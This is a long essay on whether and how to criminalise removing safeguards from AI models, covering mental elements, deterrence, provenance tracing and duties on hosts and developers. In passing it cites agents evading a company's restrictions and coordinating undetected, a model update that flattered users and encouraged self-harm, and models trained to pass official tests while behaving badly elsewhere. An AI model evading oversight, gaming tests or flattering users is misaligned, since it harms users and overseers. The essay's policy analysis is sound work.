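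The sponsors justify the 20-year maximum by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the length of the sentence but not the bill's use of recklessness, which is easier to prove than the mental element in either nuclear statute. One federal statute punishes people who "knowingly participate" in developing an atomic weapon. Another, which has a 20-year maximum, covers people who wilfully take part in a weapons programme run by a terrorist organisation or a state that sponsors terrorism. Under federal law, someone who kills a person through gross carelessness faces at most eight years, so a reckless violator of the Sanders-Casar bill could receive more than twice that sentence even if no one was hurt.

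The sponsors' summary also covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Most American courts hold that a person cannot attempt something recklessly, because attempting means trying to do it. The ban on attempts would therefore mainly affect people who tried to build a prohibited system and failed.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

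### A treaty limit on further training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. The treaty would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a finished model further.

That limit is aimed at people who make models more capable, and removing safeguards takes too little computing to reach it. Using 100 examples to remove the refusals from a model like the hobbyist's would take less than one ten-millionth of the permitted computing. An individual could do this to a powerful model every day and stay far below the limit.

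A treaty binds states, so each country would also have to write the limit into its own criminal law, as countries do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States implemented that convention with a statute so broad that prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct. A vague national ban on "dangerous" further training could lead to similar prosecutions. A numerical limit would avoid them, but it also would not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards in seconds.

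### The case for punishing people before anyone is hurt

The usual argument for an offence that applies before any harm occurs is that some harms are too large to remedy afterwards. Damages cannot restore thousands of lives, and no court order can recall the copies of a model that strangers have saved. A law that applies only after a disaster can be used to punish the person responsible, but by then it is too late to stop them.

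The sponsors of the American bill rely on evidence from large companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cites an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when more than 1,000 AI agents got around the company's restrictions and coordinated with each other, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The incident is good evidence that a well-resourced developer can lose control of its systems and notice late, but weaker evidence about individuals, who mostly modify less capable models than such a company runs internally.

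An offence triggered by harm would also make punishment depend on luck. Suppose 1,000 people each publish a modified model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping somebody cause a massacre. On average, one of those models will lead to a massacre. The offence would punish the person who modified it and leave the other 999 alone, although all of them took the same risk. The law already punishes some risky conduct that causes no harm. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, and many American states punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death or serious injury. The Model Penal Code, a set of draft laws that many states have copied, treats such recklessness as a minor crime with a maximum of one year in prison.

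Courts know from long experience that drunk driving kills people, but they would have to estimate the danger from a modified text model without comparable records.

Existing law also covers many dangerous people before they hurt anyone. Someone who modifies a model to make a biological weapon may be guilty of attempt or conspiracy, and American law provides for up to life in prison for knowingly developing a biological agent for use as a weapon. A new offence would therefore mainly extend liability to people who do not intend harm, or whose intent prosecutors cannot prove. Its value depends on how much danger these people create.

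That danger probably depends on when the stripped model is released as well as how powerful it is. The first stripped version of an exceptionally capable model gives the public something it did not have before, while the hundredth adds much less because anyone with bad intentions can already use the others. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong for the first release of a new and very dangerous capability, but weak for most of the stripped models already online.

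### Objections to a new offence

A criminal statute has to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical version of a crime. A ban on models that "can easily be modified" into something more dangerous could be challenged on the same ground, because it also requires people to assess something that has not happened. But the Court did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

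Supporters of an offence could avoid much of the vagueness by defining it narrowly. A regulator could publish a list of covered models, much as governments list controlled drugs, and the statute could specify the prohibited act, such as disabling a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A hobbyist could check the list in a few minutes. The list would always lag behind new releases, and naming a leaked model could advertise it. These weaknesses would let some dangerous conduct go unpunished, but they would not expose harmless people to prison.

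Many lawyers, especially in continental Europe, also hold that criminal law should be the last resort, or *ultima ratio*, and that a state should imprison people only when milder measures are not enough. Williams and colleagues apply a similar idea to regulation when they keep duties on modifiers in reserve. Defenders of an offence can answer that the milder measures have obvious gaps, since civil damages have little effect on a poor modifier and regulatory thresholds exempt nearly everyone. They can add that a state that prefers milder measures need not wait for a catastrophe before using criminal law. This answer is convincing for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but much less so for an ordinary one, because legislatures have hardly begun to try the alternatives.

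Making modification a crime could also conflict with free expression, because publishing a model can be a way of communicating. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked films on DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. Prosecutors could apply that reasoning to weights, which people can't read as they can read source code. The argument would be harder to make if the state punished a modifier because her model produced offensive opinions or violent stories. An offence limited to technical help with weapons or attacks on computers has a better chance of surviving a challenge, though a court would still ask whether it restricts more speech than it needs to.

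A ban on deliberately removing safeguards would also affect research. Without an exemption, Qi and colleagues might have committed the offence by showing how cheaply people can remove a model's safeguards, even though they meant to warn others. A useful precedent is the American law on biological agents, which prohibits knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no protective, research or other peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A scientist does not need a minister's authorisation first, as a tester would under the British scheme, and unpaid researchers can rely on the rule as well as laboratories can. But a researcher may learn whether her justification was good enough only after she is charged.

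One objection is that restrictions on modification could leave a few companies in control of the most capable models. Sanders describes his bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", but under its charter system the companies with the most lawyers and safety staff would find it easiest to get permission, and it is unclear how an individual would apply. People who adapt open-weight models also provide some competition and independent scrutiny. The best reply is that the pause would affect the largest companies first and would not cover smaller models, and that a legislature could give universities and small groups free licences. This reply depends on the threshold, because if individuals can one day afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, a rule written for a handful of companies will apply to them too.

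### Four mental elements and five modifiers

The objections are easier to answer if the offence covers only people who are clearly to blame. Suppose a legislature listed the most capable open-weight models and made it a crime to modify one so that its safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction no longer worked. It could require one of four things:

- **Intent.** The modifier wanted someone to be hurt.
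- **Knowledge.** The modifier knew that the safeguards no longer worked.
- **Recklessness.** The modifier was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that people would be seriously hurt, and went ahead.
- **Strict liability.** The safeguards no longer worked, whatever the modifier thought.

The table shows how each version would apply to five people. The first is a man who removes a model's safeguards so that terrorists can use it. The second is a woman who removes them because refusals annoy her, and publishes the model although she recognises that a stranger could use it to hurt people. The third is the hobbyist, who publishes her fiction model without testing it, assuming for this comparison that her original model had been on the list. The fourth is a careful modifier who tests his model, repairs any damage he finds to its safeguards and publishes it, but the safeguards have a flaw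 that no test at the time could have revealed. The fifth is a safety researcher who removes a model's safeguards on an isolated computer, measures the result and keeps the weights there.

| Modifier | Intent | Knowledge | Recklessness | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants harm | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Publishes knowing the risk | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Guilty |
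| Hobbyist who never tested | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she deliberately avoided finding out | Depends on whether she recognised the danger | Guilty |
| Safeguards failed unforeseeably | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Safety researcher | Not guilty | Guilty without an exemption | Probably not guilty | Guilty without an exemption |

An offence that required intent to cause harm would apply only to people who modify a model for that purpose, and it would add little to the existing law on attempts and weapons. It would not cover someone who knowingly publishes a dangerous model without intending harm, although that conduct is the strongest reason for creating a new offence. Prosecutors may also struggle to prove that a defendant intended harm unless the defendant left messages about their plans.

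In an invented example, 10,000 people modify listed models. Of these, 10 want to cause harm, 90 others deliberately strip the safeguards for their own reasons, and 3,000 weaken them by accident. A rule requiring intent to cause harm would cover 10 people. A rule requiring only knowledge that the safeguards were being removed would cover 100, one in 10 of whom wants to cause harm. Strict liability would cover 3,100, and that share would fall to one in 310. The real proportions are unknown, but people weaken safeguards by accident often enough that strict liability would mostly convict people who did not know they had done anything wrong.

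A legislature must decide both the level of the mental element and what it applies to, as the case of the safety researcher shows. She knows that the model's safeguards are gone, so she would be guilty under a rule that requires only knowledge of that. She is probably not reckless, because keeping the model isolated makes the danger small and her research helps to justify it. Recklessness is normally a lower standard than knowledge, but here it protects her better because it concerns the danger to other people rather than the state of the model.

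A legislature could combine the two by requiring that the modifier knew the safeguards were gone and was reckless about the harm. This would convict the man who wants harm and, if the risk was substantial, the woman who publishes. It would acquit the researcher and the careful modifier, and also the hobbyist unless she had deliberately avoided the truth. The combined requirement fits the case for an early offence better than any single element does, because everyone it convicts has chosen to expose others to a danger they understood.

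Recklessness is hard to apply to disasters that are very unlikely but very large. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a skier speeding out of control had killed another man. The Supreme Court of Colorado held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that courts should consider how serious the harm would be. A small chance of helping someone start an epidemic could therefore count as a substantial risk.

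The modifier would still have to be aware of that risk. The research does not settle how much danger open-weight models add, so a modifier who has read it may honestly conclude that her model adds none. Even if she is wrong, she is not consciously ignoring a risk. A jury may doubt that she believed this, but the prosecution has to prove that she did not believe it.

The hobbyist was reckless if she suspected a problem when she decided not to test her model, and at most negligent if she didn't. American courts also treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts use the same test in criminal trials. Simply not running a test would rarely meet that standard, but cancelling one after seeing bad early results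 might.

The Supreme Court considered strict liability for a modified object in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police had found a rifle altered so that it could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Its owner, who faced up to 10 years in prison, testified that it had never fired automatically for him and that he did not know it could. The Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle illegal, because many people own guns innocently and Congress had not clearly said that it wanted to imprison owners who did not know. People who fine-tune models could also be unaware of a feature that makes their model illegal.

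Congress could still expressly impose strict liability by statute, and there is a case for doing so where the danger is extreme and mental states are hard to prove. Strict liability might make people more careful or persuade them to leave listed models alone. This argument fails for the careful modifier. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), the Privy Council, then the highest court for Singapore, quashed the conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had told him about. It reasoned that strict liability makes sense only if the people subject to it can do something to obey the law. The careful modifier had already tested and repaired his model, so his only further precaution was not to publish it.

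### Curiosity, principle and other motives

Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is the reason for doing it. The woman in the table meant to remove the safeguards. Her motive might have been irritation, a belief that refusals are censorship, a wish for admiration from other users, or curiosity. None of these motives changes whether she knew the safeguards were gone.

Courts have long distinguished intent from motive. In *Chandler v DPP* (1964), campaigners against nuclear weapons had planned to enter an airbase in England and stop aircraft from taking off, believing this would make the country safer. The House of Lords upheld their convictions because their immediate purpose was to obstruct the base, and their reasons for doing so were no defence. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes it in protest against the power of AI companies would have the same difficulty.

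The closest precedent for a curious programmer is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 to show how weak security was on connected computers. He tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and the program crashed machines across the United States. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access computers without authorisation. The prosecution did not need to prove that he intended to cause damage. The offence carried up to five years in prison, but the trial judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

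A judge can consider motive at sentencing because it affects how much blame a person deserves and how likely they are to reoffend. Someone who modified a model out of curiosity, then took the file down and warned other people, gives the court more reason to be lenient than someone who keeps publishing new versions. Leniency is not guaranteed, though, and a conviction can end someone's career even if the sentence is light.

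A legislature could instead make motive part of the offence, for example by punishing only people who modify models for money. This would protect hobbyists, but it would leave out much of the danger, because people often publish models stripped of their safeguards for free, and a free model may spread further than one that costs $20 a month. Profit might justify a longer sentence, since it gives a person a reason to continue, but the lack of it is a poor reason to exempt someone who knowingly publishes a dangerous model.

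### What licences, registration and testing duties would add

Proving a modifier's intent is hard, so a legislature could create duties that are easier to check. It could require people to obtain a licence before modifying a listed model, to register the modified version, or to test it before publishing it. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the person had not complied.

Hobbyists in other fields already face similar rules. In the UK, a member of the public needs a licence to possess certain chemicals that people can use to make explosives. German law offers a closer parallel to modifying AI models because it covers people who alter living things at home. Anyone who does genetic engineering outside an approved facility risks a fine of up to €50,000, even if the experiment is harmless. Releasing a modified organism without permission can lead to up to three years in prison. The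 law thus punishes release more heavily than private tinkering, which would also be sensible for models.

A licence gives the state the most control, since an official can refuse permission before any training starts. It is also the most burdensome of the three options, so it makes sense only if it covers very few models. Roll Call reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. This may be reasonable for a project that lasts a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the hobbyist's training run takes about five hours. If only 1% of the two million models on Hugging Face needed a licence, and each application took an official ten hours, reviewing them would occupy about 110 people for a year.

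Registration is less intrusive, because the modifier only has to tell an authority who she is and what she changed. People who want to cause harm will not register, but prosecutors could then convict them for failing to register, without proving their plans. The penalty would have to be modest, since most people who fail to register will not have heard of the rule. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a former convict, because nothing had alerted her to the duty. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring hosting sites to show a notice about registration to anyone who uploads a version of a listed model.

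Under a rule that requires knowledge, a hobbyist who modifies a model is safer if she never tests it. A duty to test addresses this problem most directly. If publishing a modified version of a listed model without testing it were a minor offence, she could no longer avoid liability by staying ignorant. If the test showed that the safeguards had failed, she would commit the serious offence only if she published the model anyway and was reckless about the harm. If the model passed, she would have good evidence that she had acted neither knowingly nor recklessly.

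The duty would work only if the authority chose the test and offered it for free. Results vary greatly between tests, and the hobbyist, who spent less than $50 on her fine-tune, would not pay several hundred to examine it. Treating a pass as proof of safety would also be risky, because an attacker could train a model to behave well on the official test and badly elsewhere. A legislature could deal with this by letting prosecutors use other evidence of what the modifier knew, so that a pass would protect the hobbyist but not someone who had designed the model to cheat.

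## Finding modifiers and deterring them

A duty to register or test a modified model works only if the authorities can find people who ignore it. This is difficult because a person can fine-tune a model at home without telling anyone, and the only result is a file on a private disk.

### How a modification could come to light

The easiest modifications to find are the ones people publish. 10a Labs found thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face, mainly by searching for words such as "uncensored" in several languages. This kind of search misses models with innocent names, files that people share privately, and models like the hobbyist's, whose maker may not know that the refusals are weaker. To identify the person behind an account, police would have to ask the site for an email address and connection records, but a careful uploader may have used a disposable address and hidden their location.

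Cloud providers keep better records of who their customers are. When someone rents a chip, the provider usually has their name, payment card and a log of the hours used. But these records rarely show what the chip computed, so the hobbyist's five hours would look like any other customer's. Many modifiers don't need a cloud provider. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the modified models it found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a home graphics card or a laptop, and often to modify on a home computer.

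Victims sometimes report harm, especially when somebody makes a sexual image of them. But a victim of fraud sees only a convincing email and cannot tell whether a modified model, an ordinary one or a person wrote it. Even a useful report normally leads police to the person who used the model, and that person may have downloaded it from a stranger.

The best evidence is on the modifier's computer, where police may find the training data, the commands and messages about the modifier's purpose. Police normally need grounds for suspicion to search it, so this evidence mostly turns up in investigations that began for another reason. Encryption can also block a search. British authorities can order a suspect to hand over the key, but refusing carries at most two years in prison, or five in cases involving child indecency or national security. A suspect who faces ten years for adapting a model for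 fraud might therefore refuse.

### Tracing a model to its source

If a law covers only modified versions of certain powerful models, investigators must establish which original a suspicious model came from. Uploaders often don't say. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed.

Investigators who have a model's weights can compare them with those of known models, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original pattern in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied this comparison to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one of the models had been fine-tuned on a large amount of text.

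Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples a small part of a model's file in about two minutes, without downloading the rest. It identified the correct parent for all 13 test models whose parent was in the comparison set, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These samples are small, and zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3%. The tool can also return an inconclusive result, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

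Tracing is harder when a model runs on someone else's server and investigators can only send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect model random pieces of text and record the first token of each reply. They do the same with the possible parent and a set of unrelated models. They declare a match if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the declared matches were correct, and they identified 80% to 90% of the derived models. However, none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the test assumes that the modifier is not trying to hide the model's origin.

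*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, reports less encouraging results. When each method wrongly matched 1% of unrelated model pairs, one that examines a model's internal workings caught 63% of derived models. The paper's own method, which introduces spelling mistakes into questions and checks whether two models' answers change in similar ways, caught 40% using only the answers.

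Even a 1% false positive rate matters a great deal when few of the services tested run a modified version of a listed model. Suppose investigators test 10,000 online services, and 100 of them do. A method that catches 40% of these finds 40, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 services. Only 29% of the flagged services would be running the listed model, which may justify a closer look but not a prosecution.

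Original developers could make a model easier to trace by planting a secret mark in it before release. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one earlier type of mark, while its proposed mark survived both fine-tuning and merging with another model. The method's own developers ran these tests. Nobody can add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

These methods can show that a model descends from Llama, but not who modified it or what that person knew. They are most useful against someone who lies about a model's origin, for example to avoid a licence. The hobbyist would probably name the original on her download page anyway.

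### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people commit a crime if its benefit to them exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of a penalty that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid should therefore deter an act worth less than $1,000 to them.

Suppose a modifier values publishing a stripped model at $500, for the enjoyment and admiration it brings her, and would pay $100,000 to avoid a year in prison. The probabilities in the table are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

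| What the modifier does | Chance of an investigation | Chance that it identifies her | Chance of conviction after that | Overall chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes under her own name | 5% | 95% | 40% | 1.9% | $1,900 |
| Publishes anonymously | 5% | 10% | 40% | 0.2% | $200 |
| Keeps the model at home | 0.01% | 100% | 40% | 0.004% | $4 |

On these figures, the law deters her only if she would publish under her own name. If only the sentence changed, it would have to rise from one year to two and a half to deter her from publishing anonymously. If keeping the model at home were also worth $500 to her, deterring that would take a sentence of 125 years. The same law would most frighten people who are open and careful, since they are the easiest to identify.

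Raising the chance of punishment can also deter modifiers, without a longer sentence. If better tracing raised the share of anonymous publishers identified from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty would rise from $200 to $600, enough to deter her. But she could respond by hiding more carefully, which takes little effort.

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In a 2013 review of the research, Daniel Nagin concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, while making long sentences even longer does little. One reason is that many offenders give little weight to the distant future. Severity can still have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about a fifth among people who faced 25 years to life for another serious crime. But those people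 already had two serious convictions and knew the threat was real, which would not be true of most people who modify models.

File sharing in Sweden is a closer parallel to private modification. In April 2009 a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared music and films illegally. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months. The effect then faded, probably because there was little enforcement. A new offence for modifying AI models might likewise deter people only until they noticed that the police rarely charged anyone.

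No penalty deters an accident that the modifier doesn't know about, although it may persuade people to test their models or stop publishing them.

### Modifiers abroad

Even if investigators identify a modifier, the person may live in a country that will not extradite them. The four developers whom Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Of these, only the United Kingdom has a working extradition treaty with the United States. Extradition treaties also usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A country that made it a crime to modify a listed model could therefore rarely use that law against people elsewhere until other governments passed similar laws.

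A country can still charge people who live abroad, which may stop them from travelling or using foreign banks. These restrictions are a real penalty for someone who runs a business, but they matter much less to an anonymous teenager with no plans to travel.

### Pistol conversion devices

Governments already try to control cheap modifications of other dangerous goods. One example in the United States is the "switch", a coin-sized part that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously. People can buy one online for as little as $20 or make one with a 3D printer.

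Federal law treats a conversion device as a machine gun, even if nobody has fitted it to a pistol. Illegal possession carries up to 10 years in prison, and possessing one to further a drug-trafficking crime carries at least 30. These penalties date from the 1980s, yet the number of conversion devices that police recovered and reported to the federal firearms agency rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect greater police attention, and nobody knows how many devices there would be without the law. But severe penalties did not prevent rapid growth once the devices became cheap and easy to get.

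Prosecutors have also targeted suppliers. In September 2024, federal authorities in Massachusetts announced that they had seized more than 350 website addresses they linked to sales of switches and silencers from China. Investigators had by then recovered over 700 conversion devices. The authorities could seize the addresses without arresting the sellers, but sellers can register new ones.

Alabama passed its own ban in 2025 so that local prosecutors would not have to rely on federal ones. California went further the same year by regulating the pistols themselves. From July 2026, its law bars dealers from selling new pistols whose design lets people convert them easily with a switch. Gun-rights groups have challenged the law in court. California's approach resembles a duty on original AI developers, but a gun maker can redesign a pistol so that a particular part no longer fits, whereas nobody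 knows how to make a model's refusals permanent.

Conversion devices are also easier to police than modified models. A switch has one purpose, an officer can recognise it, and each one converts one pistol at a time. A model without refusals has many lawful uses and looks like any other file, and thousands of people can copy it. Automatic gunfire also attracts attention, whereas people can use a modified model unnoticed.

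### Software that disables emission controls

Modified diesel trucks are a closer comparison, because the modification is often a software change. Modern trucks have equipment that cleans their exhaust and a computer that monitors it. Disabling these systems can give a truck more power and better mileage.

The Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing parts that defeat emission controls. It also forbids knowingly tampering with a required "monitoring device or method". According to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026), federal prosecutors had read those words as covering a vehicle's diagnostic computer.

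CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* cites a 2020 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study that found people had removed emissions controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade. From 2020 to 2023 the EPA made defeat devices one of its top enforcement priorities. In those four financial years it completed 189 cases and obtained more than $61 million in penalties, National Law Review reports. Only 17 of the cases were criminal, and they led to a combined 54 months in prison, or about three months per case. The 189 cases amount to one for every 2,900 altered pickups, although a single case can concern a business that altered many.

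*Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business whose owner disabled trucks' monitoring software remotely from his home. The business charged up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million in two years, so it must have altered at least 950 trucks. A court sentenced the owner to four months in prison and fined him $25,000, less than 1% of the revenue. Becker's calculation suggests that such a penalty would deter few people, even if they were certain to receive it.

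In 2026 the chance of a criminal penalty fell almost to zero. In January the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News reports that the order affected more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. In the internal memo, the department argued that the Clean Air Act allows only civil cases for this conduct, a new theory that career prosecutors and EPA lawyers had rejected. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes, including the owner of the remote business. Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, quotes one of them calling it "a day I truly thought would never come".

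Tampering is still illegal. National Law Review notes that the Justice Department intends to keep bringing civil cases, that states have their own bans, and that prosecutors still pursue tampering when it accompanies other crimes such as smuggling. A future administration could prosecute violations from this period, because the time limit for bringing charges is five years. But a truck owner who looks only at the next year or two has less reason to worry than before. Enforcement of a law on AI models could weaken in the same way, especially if prosecutors had to stretch an older statute to cover them.

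Altered trucks are easier to find than modified models because they have number plates and drive on public roads, where a state can test their exhaust. Most owners also pay a business for the work, and that business has customers and bank records. A person can remove a model's refusals alone, for less than the price of a tank of diesel. The EPA can also estimate the damage from altered trucks because nearly all of them pollute more, whereas most modified models probably hurt nobody and a very small number might do great harm.

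### Amateur radio

Governments license amateur radio hobbyists rather than approving each piece of their equipment. In the United States, about 750,000 people hold an amateur licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which requires them to pass an exam. They may build and modify most of their own transmitters without asking permission each time. They must broadcast their call sign, a unique identifying code, at least every ten minutes during a conversation.

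With a similar licence for people who modify powerful models, officials would not need to review every fine-tune. An exam could teach hobbyists that harmless training data can weaken refusals, and hosting sites could ask for a licence number before accepting a modified version of a listed model.

The radio system works partly because other people can hear unlicensed or disruptive operators and locate their transmitters. Many hobbyists report abuse because it ruins their conversations. In 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000 for a licensed operator who had transmitted on frequencies that firefighters were using during a wildfire in Idaho. A person who modifies a model at home sends out no signal, and her neighbours have no reason to complain. A licence would therefore help to educate people who publish openly, but would do little to find those who don't.

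### Duties on hosting sites

Because individual modifiers are hard to find, a government could place duties on the companies they depend on. Hosting sites are an obvious choice, since they receive every public upload.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site is not liable for illegal files that it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of them and fails to act quickly. It must let people report illegal content, and must inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything its users post. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most civil claims against websites over what their users post, but not federal criminal charges. These rules matter only if a file or the way someone offers it is illegal, and neither usually is when the file is a text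 model modified to stop refusing requests.

Hosting sites also have their own policies. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models they counted as lacking safeguards. The flag is a "not for all audiences" label and doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

A modest duty would require hosting sites to make uploaders name the original model and to check their answers automatically. This looks feasible, since at two minutes per model, the tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir could examine all of the nearly three million models on Hugging Face in about 40 days with 100 computers. But if it wrongly matched even 0.1% of them, the site would face almost 3,000 false accusations. The tool also identifies only a model's parent, so the site would still need separate tests of whether the safeguards work.

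Removing files has limited effect once people have copied them. 10a Labs reports that other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of a single modifier's 192 stripped models. Only 24% of those who strip models also repackage them, so punishing the original modifier would not affect most of the people who spread the copies.

A duty on the most convenient sources of stripped models may achieve more. Among the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. The most popular family of stripped models owes much of its success to its place in Ollama's catalogue. If Ollama required users to confirm their age or identity before installing such models, determined people would get them elsewhere, but many application builders might choose an ordinary model.

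Some of the companies involved are easy to find. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, paid the creator of that same model family to make a version that rarely refuses requests, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it. A regulator could contact Venice.ai far more easily than the people who published those copies. None of this is evidence that Venice.ai broke any law.

### Duties on cloud providers

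A government could require cloud providers to check customers' identities and keep records for the police. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in 2024, which would also require providers to report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Identity checks could help investigators who already have a suspect. Reports on large training runs would not reveal people who remove a model's refusals, because removing them can take less than a minute on a single chip.

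To find people who modify models without authorisation, a cloud provider would have to inspect what its customers compute, including hospitals' patient records and companies' trade secrets. It would still miss modifiers who use their own computers.

People who modify closed models should be easier to find and deter. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service knows the customer, sees the training data and can test the modified model before letting anyone use it. If a customer evades these checks, as in the covert attack on GPT-4, the developer can still close the account and shut down the modified model.

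### Duties on original developers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compare imposing duties on modifiers with imposing them on original developers and with adding no new regulation.

Legal duties on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against the person who created the risk, and well-meaning modifiers would know what they are required to do. But there are thousands of modifiers, and some would ignore the rules because they lacked the money to comply or thought nobody would catch them. The regulator would need more staff to supervise so many people, and the cost of compliance could drive small companies out of the market.

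Duties on original developers would affect fewer and richer organisations, many of which already take some of the necessary steps. A developer could check who its customers are, monitor fine-tuning, or leave a safety margin when assessing a model, on the assumption that somebody will later make it more dangerous. However, a regulator might have no power over a modifier who evaded these measures, and a developer could set up a separate company to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do itself. Strict duties might also lead developers to ban useful modifications or keep long records of private conversations.

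Clarifying civil law and publishing voluntary guidance would be quick and burden few people, and courts might use the guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care. But people with little money or time may ignore voluntary guidance, and injured people often lack the information to prove their case. Civil claims also do little to deter modifiers who cannot pay damages.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone. Governments that regulate original developers should also require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Before imposing any duties on modifiers, governments should investigate whether modified models were involved in real cases of harm.

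Modifiers are hard to find, which supports this order. A regulator can name every leading developer but not most of the people who modify their models. However, Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they list would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer cannot monitor fine-tuning on a stranger's computer or check the identity of someone who got a copy from a friend. The recommendation is therefore strongest for closed models, which are already easier to control.

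For open-weight models, most of the useful duties apply before release. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month. A developer could first give a model to a limited group of testers, or offer it only through an online service, and publish the weights later if no serious problem appeared. A law could require this staged release for the most capable models.

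### The case for releasing weights

Restrictive duties could also make modified models harder to detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people into channels that nobody can inspect. Researchers can count stripped models only because they appear on public hosting sites, so driving modifiers away from those sites would make detection less likely.

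The paper supports this with evidence from related areas. Despite American export controls, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would do so if developers stopped releasing weights. A hobbyist is also very different from a chip smuggler, and may simply use another model.

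Open weights also help safety researchers. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the most advanced ones. Without the weights, outsiders would depend much more on what companies chose to reveal.

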